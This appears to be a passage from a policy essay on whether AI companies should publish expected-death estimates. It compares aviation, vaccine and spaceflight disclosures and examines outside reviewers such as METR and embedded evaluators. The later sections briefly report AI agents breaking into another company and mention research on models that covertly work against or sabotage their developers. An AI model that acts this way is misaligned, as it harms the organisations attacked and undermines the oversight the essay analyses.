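Viscusi's experiments are better evidence against making an estimate than against publishing one, because they compare companies that had done an analysis with one that had not. No version included a company that published its figures before anyone was hurt, so we cannot tell whether jurors would have treated such a company better or worse than one whose lawyers had to hand over a secret memo.

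There is some reason to think jurors would treat a company better if it had published its estimate of the deaths it expected. In a case over a faulty door latch on a Chrysler minivan, lawyers for a dead boy's family accused the company of calculating that it would be cheaper to hide the defect than to fix it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeal court overturned. Lawyers could not accuse a company of hiding the danger if it had published its estimate and named the missing safeguard. They could still argue that the company knew about the danger, and could quote its chief executive as evidence.

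The company's reasons would probably matter too. Both Viscusi's follow-up and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people are more forgiving when a decision to accept deaths might save other lives. But the participants had no reason to doubt the benefits they read about. In a real trial, the victims' lawyers would argue that the company had exaggerated the number of lives saved, and jurors who believed them might punish the company more severely.

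Any estimate of how the number itself affects jurors is close to a guess. In Viscusi's study, the median award was 4.4 times the company's value for a life when that value was $800,000, and 3.3 times when it was $3 million. If jurors reacted to $10 million in the same way, they would award $33 million to $44 million in punitive damages per victim. A company could avoid this anchor by stating the deaths it expects without putting a dollar value on them. Jurors might then anchor on the number of deaths instead, and nobody has tested how they would respond to a figure like 1,000.

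Public anger on the day of the announcement might be milder than a jury's, because an advance estimate has no identifiable victims and people usually respond less strongly to statistics than to individuals. Viscusi's participants, by contrast, knew that people had died, and Tetlock's read about a named child. The public's reaction could be very different after an attack, when newspapers would print photographs of the dead beside the company's forecast.

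Researchers could test much of this cheaply by adapting Viscusi's method. One group of mock jurors would read about an AI company that never estimated the deaths, and another about a company that hid its estimate. Two more groups would read about companies that published their estimates, one that released its model to save lives and one that released it to keep up with a rival. Detecting a difference like that between 85% and 76% would take about 300 people per group, or 1,200 in all. The study would lack the lawyers and grieving families of a real trial, but it would compare the choices a company's legal department faces.

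## Industries and regulators that published or withheld expected deaths

Regulators, a drug company and a space agency have each decided what to tell people about harm they foresaw. One vaccine campaign continued with changed advice after a frank announcement, and another collapsed. An aviation regulator withheld its forecast of crashes from the public, and a second plane crashed three months later.

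### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS kept pushing it down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond. It then estimated what would happen if Boeing never fixed the software, and completed the estimate on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

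The FAA estimated that the 737 MAX would have 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Unlike Ford's rollover memo, the FAA's analysis dealt with the defect that later killed people.

FAA staff presented the analysis to a review board in Seattle three times between November 2018 and February 2019. A Boeing safety engineer attended each meeting as an observer, according to the FAA's written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives. The FAA did not tell the public, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX soon afterwards. Parts of the analysis reached the press that summer, and a House committee released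 the document on 11 December 2019.

It would be wrong to say that the FAA accepted 2,921 deaths, because that figure assumed Boeing would never fix the software. The risk before July was much smaller. As a rough calculation, suppose that an average of 400 aircraft flew during those eight months, and spread the 15.4 crashes evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each:

400 × 8/12 × 15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.03 crashes

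That is about a 3% chance of a crash and five expected deaths. The FAA could have published either figure from the same analysis, 2,921 or five, but readers would have needed both to judge its decision.

Both figures were probably far too low, because the FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's pilots took more than 10 seconds to react, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. If one pilot in ten failed, the forecast would rise to 154 crashes, and the chance of a crash before July would rise to about 25%.

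Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had chosen a similar figure for a different analysis after asking several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly. Their answers varied wildly, and he settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

If the FAA had published its forecast in December 2018, pilots could have challenged the 1 in 100 figure, airlines could have demanded simulator training and passengers could have booked other planes. We can't know whether this would have grounded the MAX before March 2019. The FAA has said that the analysis was never its only basis for decisions and that it had already decided to require a redesign. According to HSToday, the transport department's inspector general later found that the agency's steps were in line with its overall process for assessing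 risk after an accident, but if so, that process was inadequate.

Secrecy also made the process harder to fix. Congress ordered a review by the National Academies of Sciences, which recommended independent peer review and better treatment of uncertainty. But the FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis even with that panel, and the House committee never found out which senior FAA leaders had known about the forecast.

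### Blood clots and the AstraZeneca vaccine

In early 2021 regulators began to suspect that AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused rare blood clots, some of them fatal. By the end of March the British medicines regulator had received 79 reports from about 20 million doses. At a televised briefing on 7 April, officials presented charts comparing the risk of clots with the benefits of vaccination. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studied how to communicate risk, had made the charts for the regulator.

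The figures below, from The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021), are per 100,000 people at the low infection level Britain had that March.

| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented in 16 weeks | Serious harms from the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

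The benefit was about 70 times the harm for people in their sixties, but slightly smaller than the harm for people in their twenties. The government's vaccine advisers recommended offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine where one was available. Older people continued to receive AstraZeneca's.

The charts compared the clots with intensive-care admissions, not expected deaths. The Winton Centre chose admissions because it thought people would see them as about as serious as the clots, which could kill or cause long-term disability (The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021)). Readers could therefore compare the two columns without deciding how many mild infections equal one clot. An AI company weighing faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic would have much more trouble finding a common unit.

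The advice depended heavily on the assumptions. At a medium level of infection, vaccination prevented 2.2 intensive-care admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties, according to the Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). That was twice the rate of clots, which reversed the balance in favour of vaccination. The European Medicines Agency set no age limit, and The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* noted that infections were then more common in the rest of Europe than in Britain. The 16-week period also mattered, because the benefit would keep growing for as long as the virus circulated and the vaccine worked, whereas the charts counted the clots only once.

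The Winton Centre published new charts a month later, when the regulator had more data, and marked the old ones as out of date. European experts adapted the format for their own charts, which the Italian medicines agency (AIFA) published. Officials publicly stated that a product they were distributing would seriously harm a few people, and the campaign continued. This doesn't prove that the charts preserved confidence in the vaccine, since nobody ran the same campaign without them.

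### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could increase the long-term risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose. The government suspended the programme.

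Sanofi warned that its vaccine might make some children severely ill but did not forecast a number of deaths, so its announcement is only a partial precedent for what Greenblatt proposed. The warning also came too late for parents to refuse the vaccine. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* estimates that 80% to 85% of the vaccinated children had already had dengue. The vaccine might have increased the risk of severe illness for the remaining children, roughly 125,000 to 165,000, and most parents had no way of knowing whether their child was one of them.

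The Philippines recorded 561 dengue deaths in the first seven months of 2019. Dengvaxia protects only some of those who have had dengue before, so some vaccinated children would have died of the disease even if the vaccine had harmed nobody. The public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for such deaths. Similarly, if an AI company had forecast an epidemic, people could attribute the next unexplained outbreak to its model.

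Heidi Larson and colleagues surveyed Filipinos about vaccines in 2015 and again in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82% to 21%, though part of that drop may be people who still agreed, but less strongly. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reported a later survey in which confidence had risen but was still below its 2015 level.

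Vaccination rates for other diseases also fell, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* attributes these outbreaks partly to the scare, which politicians and inaccurate reporting had made worse. Staff shortages and the difficulty of reaching remote islands also kept vaccination rates down, so Sanofi's announcement cannot explain the whole decline. But its true warning about one vaccine probably led some parents to refuse others that would have protected their children.

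Sanofi still had good reason to disclose the finding, because doctors needed it to avoid vaccinating more children who had never had dengue. The World Health Organization (WHO) later recommended testing people for past infection before vaccinating them. The more serious failure was that officials began vaccinating without explaining the possible danger to parents. The WHO described it as a theoretical possibility in July 2016, three months after the programme began. If officials had explained it before vaccinating anyone, parents could have weighed the risk or waited for more evidence.

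### Rockets and plutonium

American space law comes closer than any AI law to setting a limit on expected deaths. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a company may launch a rocket only if the expected number of public casualties (deaths and serious injuries) is no more than 0.0001. At that limit, 10,000 launches would cause one casualty on average. The risk to any individual must not exceed one in a million. The company must also tell the public where debris from a normal flight could fall, but this rule does not require it to publish its casualty estimate.

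The collective and individual limits can give very different results. In the earlier example of an AI release expected to kill 2,000 people, each person's risk of 1 in 4 million is well within the individual limit for a rocket launch, but the expected deaths are 20 million times the collective limit. A company that published only the individual risk could make the release sound safer than a rocket launch.

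Even if the expected number of casualties is low enough, the launch rules require operators to take further precautions against failures with severe consequences, such as being able to destroy a rocket that goes off course. Since 2016 operators have also had to add together the risks from the main hazards (FAA), because a launch could pass a separate test for each hazard and still be too dangerous overall. An AI company could likewise underestimate a model's total risk by judging chemical, biological and cyber risks one at a time.

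NASA published a fuller estimate before it launched the Cassini probe to Saturn in October 1997. Cassini carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide for electric power and was due to fly past Earth in 1999 to gain speed. The National Environmental Policy Act required NASA to describe the possible harm before the launch. NASA's *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Cassini Mission* (1997) gives the expected number of cancer deaths worldwide over 50 years, alongside the agency's 1995 estimates. The pre-launch figure below is NASA's probability multiplied by its average toll.

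| Stage | 1995 estimate | 1997 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Not covered | 0.000006 |
| Early launch | 0.00000046 | 0.000055 |
| Late launch | 0.00000037 | 0.000092 |
| Flight past Earth | 0.0017 | 0.000098 |
| Whole mission | 0.0017 | 0.00025 |

The total fell to about a seventh of the earlier figure, but the estimates for the two launch stages rose more than a hundredfold. The total did not show this increase, which people living near Cape Canaveral would have had reason to care about.

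NASA also had to describe the alternatives, including cancelling the mission. A 2001 launch could have avoided the flight past Earth by using only Venus to gain speed. It would have needed a new engine and more fuel, and would have met only the minimum scientific goals. Critics could therefore ask whether the extra science justified the extra risk, which they would not have known to ask from a death estimate alone.

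The argument continued after publication. The physicist Michio Kaku claimed that NASA had consistently underestimated the danger, and he went through the agency's physics line by line in *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission*. Mother Jones' *Cassini Controversy* (1997) reported that an accident during the flight past Earth could kill at most 120 people, but NASA had given 120 as the average. Cassini launched anyway and passed Earth safely, though one safe flight is almost no evidence about whether an estimate of 0.00025 deaths was right.

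NASA could comfortably publish its estimate because it was a tiny fraction of one death. Routine legal requirements can make American agencies publish much larger estimates, even embarrassing ones. In August 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed weaker rules for power plants and estimated that they could cause up to 1,400 additional early deaths a year by 2030. The number made headlines and critics used it against the agency, but it still issued the final rule the following year.

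### The conditions that made publication easier

The main cases differ in four ways that matter for an AI company.

| Case | Who stood behind the number | Choice for those at risk | Evidence | Could an adversary use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Regulator, which withheld it | Other planes, if passengers had known | A guess about pilots | No |
| AstraZeneca | Regulator, with independent experts | Other vaccines | Reported clots and infection rates | No |
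| Dengvaxia | The manufacturer | None after vaccination | Trial data, but children's infection history mostly unknown | No |
| Cassini | NASA, under a disclosure law | None for individuals | Hardware tests and modelling | No |
| AI release above a threshold | Usually the company alone | None for most potential victims | Small trials and expert judgement | Yes |

The FAA kept its forecast secret, so having a regulator did not guarantee publication. The British charts came with official advice about who should take which vaccine, so people learned of the danger and what to do about it on the same day. A law made publication a normal step for Cassini, so the existence of an estimate was not evidence of unusual callousness. AI companies have less support of this kind, since neither the European Code of Practice nor California's law sets a limit on expected deaths. A company that announced 1,000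 expected deaths would, much like Sanofi, be reporting bad news about its own product without an official standard to compare it with.

People offered AstraZeneca's vaccine could choose another, and those who risked harm from it also stood to benefit. Potential victims of an engineered pandemic have no such choice and may gain little from the model. Cassini is a better comparison because a failed flight past Earth could have exposed billions of people who had no say. NASA had to publish its alternatives before launch, when legislators and the public could still object. Releasing an open-weight model is more like the Dengvaxia programme because nobody can recall the model. An acknowledgement after release would mostly tell people about a danger they could no longer avoid.

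The comparison is also limited because British officials had reports of actual clots, while an AI company's forecast would rest largely on judgement. The MAX analysis is the closest case, since its seemingly precise total depended on a guess by one person or committee. That is a reason to publish the guess along with the total. Pilots could have questioned the FAA's 1 in 100 if they had seen it, and virologists could question a company's estimate of uplift.

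These cases don't answer the objection that publicity would encourage attackers, because the harms came from faulty software or a virus, neither of which can react to publicity. AI companies could follow these precedents more closely for harms that involve no attacker. For example, OpenAI already counts conversations that show signs of suicidal planning, and users who learn that a chatbot handles such conversations badly can switch to another or seek help elsewhere. A health regulator could work with the company to estimate how many deaths the chatbot prevents and how many it contributes to, and publish both figures side by side for each age group, as the British charts did. The estimates would be uncertain, because researchers would have to find out what happened to people after the conversations ended.

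## Disclosure to an independent body instead of the public

The reader who told Greenblatt that publicity could attract attackers also suggested a compromise in which the company would report its estimate to a third party, which would decide whether to tell the public. This was hypothetical in June 2025. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside researchers examine confidential material, and governments have started collecting private reports. No reviewer appears to have received an estimate of expected deaths through these arrangements, but they show some of the problems the compromise would face.

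### What the body would need

To check an estimate of expected deaths, the body would need to see the test results and assumptions behind it, and how the company operates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. No test of Claude itself would have revealed that Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms.

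Anthropic wants its reviewers to understand how tests of AI models can mislead. A body that judged death estimates would also need virologists. It would need skilled forecasters as well, because the virologists did worst at predicting the laboratory trial.

The body would also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, including Greenblatt, investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, later extended to six days over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

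The reviewers should have no financial tie to the company. Anthropic's policy bars a reviewing organisation from holding a financial interest in the company. The people doing the review and their managers may not have relatives, partners or housemates who work there. The policy also excludes teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation.

The hardest part is setting a rule for what the body publishes. If it withheld information only about dangerous models, attackers would learn to look for the models with missing information. It could avoid this by publishing the same items on the same dates for every model, or by adding the companies' estimates together. If five companies each expected 2,000 deaths, the body could announce 10,000 for the industry without revealing which model was the least protected. The public would learn the absolute risk, which no company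 can calculate alone, but a shared total would put little pressure on any one company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most informative outside reviews so far concern automated research and the danger that AI will speed up the development of AI or weapons beyond anyone's ability to manage it. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, using non-public material from Anthropic and what it had seen when reviewing the earlier sabotage report. This material included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

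Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field, supported it.

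If Anthropic had let METR publish only a verdict, readers would have seen an endorsement. METR later wrote a second review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. However, it told readers to rely on the first review, which judged the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

METR had far more access when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered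 a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

An outside reader of the private report could therefore tell the public that the company was less sure than it had sounded. Such a reader could also catch a company that announced "fewer than 1,000 deaths" when its private estimate was 985 and might well be too low.

METR could not show the public a majority of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic had removed it, according to METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR conceded that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could give other developers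 "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). A company could similarly argue that the details behind an estimate of deaths could help attackers.

### When Anthropic must allow a review

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when two conditions are met. First, Anthropic itself has concluded that a model covered by the report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Second, the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

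Because of the first condition, a model that could help an amateur start a pandemic would trigger a mandatory review only if it was also very good at AI research. GovAI criticised the narrow conditions and said that in the meantime Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

The condition about AI research may already apply, or may soon. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, based on her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still decides whether that makes a review mandatory. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

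When a review is mandatory, Anthropic chooses the reviewer in consultation with its board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer can describe in general terms what was redacted from the public version, dispute the reasons for the redactions and say whether they affect any disagreement with Anthropic, but it cannot reveal the redacted content. It can also criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review.

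Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by subject. That makes sense because reviewers have different expertise, but a total of expected deaths combines estimates from every subject, so perhaps no reviewer would see enough of the report to check it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of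 reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. The employees cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. If Anthropic's lawyers commissioned an estimate of deaths and treated it as privileged, METR might never see it.

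SecureBio is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, the subject closest to Greenblatt's concern. It is less free than METR to disagree in public because it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another research lab, has a six-week pilot to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse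 the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They could reveal a model that sabotages its developer, but they are not designed to check how many people might die because a terrorist used ChatGPT.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved,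 and that no standards for such work exist yet.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but said the terms did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because evaluators who cannot read employees' messages, and need permission to speak to many of them, do not have employee-like access. But OpenAI agreed that Apollo could explain publicly what it was unable to assess, so readers can at least allow for the gaps.

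### Reports to governments

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the *internal* use of their models. This requirement does not cover deaths from a public release. The office must publish anonymised information about safety incidents each year from 2027, but the law does not require it to publish the companies' risk assessments.

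The EU's AI Office receives a fuller account, including the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. GovAI thought Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly matched what companies must tell California and the AI Office. Confidential reporting may therefore add little to what Anthropic already publishes, but it may add much more for companies that publish no such report.

Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. If the auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, they could approve a company whose framework allows 1,000 expected deaths. An annual audit could also come months after a release. California's AB 1405 would create a registry of AI auditors, which would help the public find out who the auditors are but would not determine what they should disclose.

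Leading AI companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI has cited its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Body | Who gives it the role | What it can tell the public | Can it stop a release? |
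|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Its findings, apart from narrow redactions | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | What Anthropic approves | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two reports, apart from confidential information | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | State law | Anonymised information about incidents | No |
| EU AI Office | EU law | What confidentiality rules allow | Yes, within the EU |

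### How well the compromise answers the objections

Private disclosure best addresses the worry about publicity. Would-be attackers would not see the report, and the body could warn hospitals or DNA suppliers without a public announcement. A leak would be more likely because more people would know about the missing safeguard, but telling a few vetted reviewers is much less dangerous than issuing a press release. Anthropic already shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees.

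Disclosure to an independent body answers the legal objection less easily. A company that shares privileged legal advice with an outsider usually loses the right to keep it from a court, which may be one reason Anthropic withholds such material from METR. A victim's lawyer could also demand the company's correspondence with the reviewer. If the reviewer had called the estimate far too low, the jury would learn that an expert had warned the company before anyone died. A favourable review could help the defence, but a cautious lawyer would want a law protecting the correspondence before the company shared its estimate.

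People at risk gain nothing directly unless the independent body makes the estimate public or persuades the company to act. This compromise replaces the public's judgement with the body's, so much depends on whom the body answers to.

### Who the reviewer depends on

METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, the credits for running their models (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But an evaluator that angers a company may not be given access again, and there are very few such companies.

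After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, but stood by their findings. A reviewer with the same worry might describe 1,000 expected deaths more gently than it should, without changing the number.

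Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that an open letter from evaluators opposed this kind of relationship.

Staff who talk to reviewers may also fear retaliation. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. This would help, but a company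 that knows who was interviewed can still guess where a finding came from.

A regulator could reduce these pressures by assigning reviewers to companies and paying them from a levy on the whole industry. A company would then have no say in who reviewed it next time. But governments can also be captured, and one that wanted its national companies to win might choose a lenient reviewer.

### If the company releases the model anyway

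Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. An outside reviewer can only criticise it, perhaps long afterwards. METR's review of the August Risk Report appeared 83 days after the report, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by then. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

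A reviewer without the power to delay a release can make only one real threat, to tell the public, which the compromise was meant to avoid. In the earlier example, 200 people a year try to cause an outbreak and the model adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose the missing safeguard will be ready in two months, and going public would double the number of attempts during that time. If the reviewer says nothing, the model adds about 167 expected deaths over the two months. If the reviewer goes public and the company withdraws the model at once, the announcement saves about 133 lives, even after counting deaths from the extra attempts. If the company ignores the criticism, the extra attempts add 200 deaths. On these invented figures, the reviewer should go public only if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 60%.

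A body that could order a two-month delay would not need to take that risk. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest, since the EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission could act without publishing the details of a missing safeguard, but the model might stay available elsewhere, and a pandemic that began outside Europe would still spread there.

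Voluntary reviewers could get part of this power by contract. A company could promise to submit its estimate 30 days before a release, answer the reviewer's objections in writing and let the reviewer report them to a regulator in confidence. If the company then went ahead over an objection, the reviewer could announce that it disagreed without saying why. Even that statement would create some attention hazard, but the public would learn from it that someone who had seen the evidence thought the release was a mistake.
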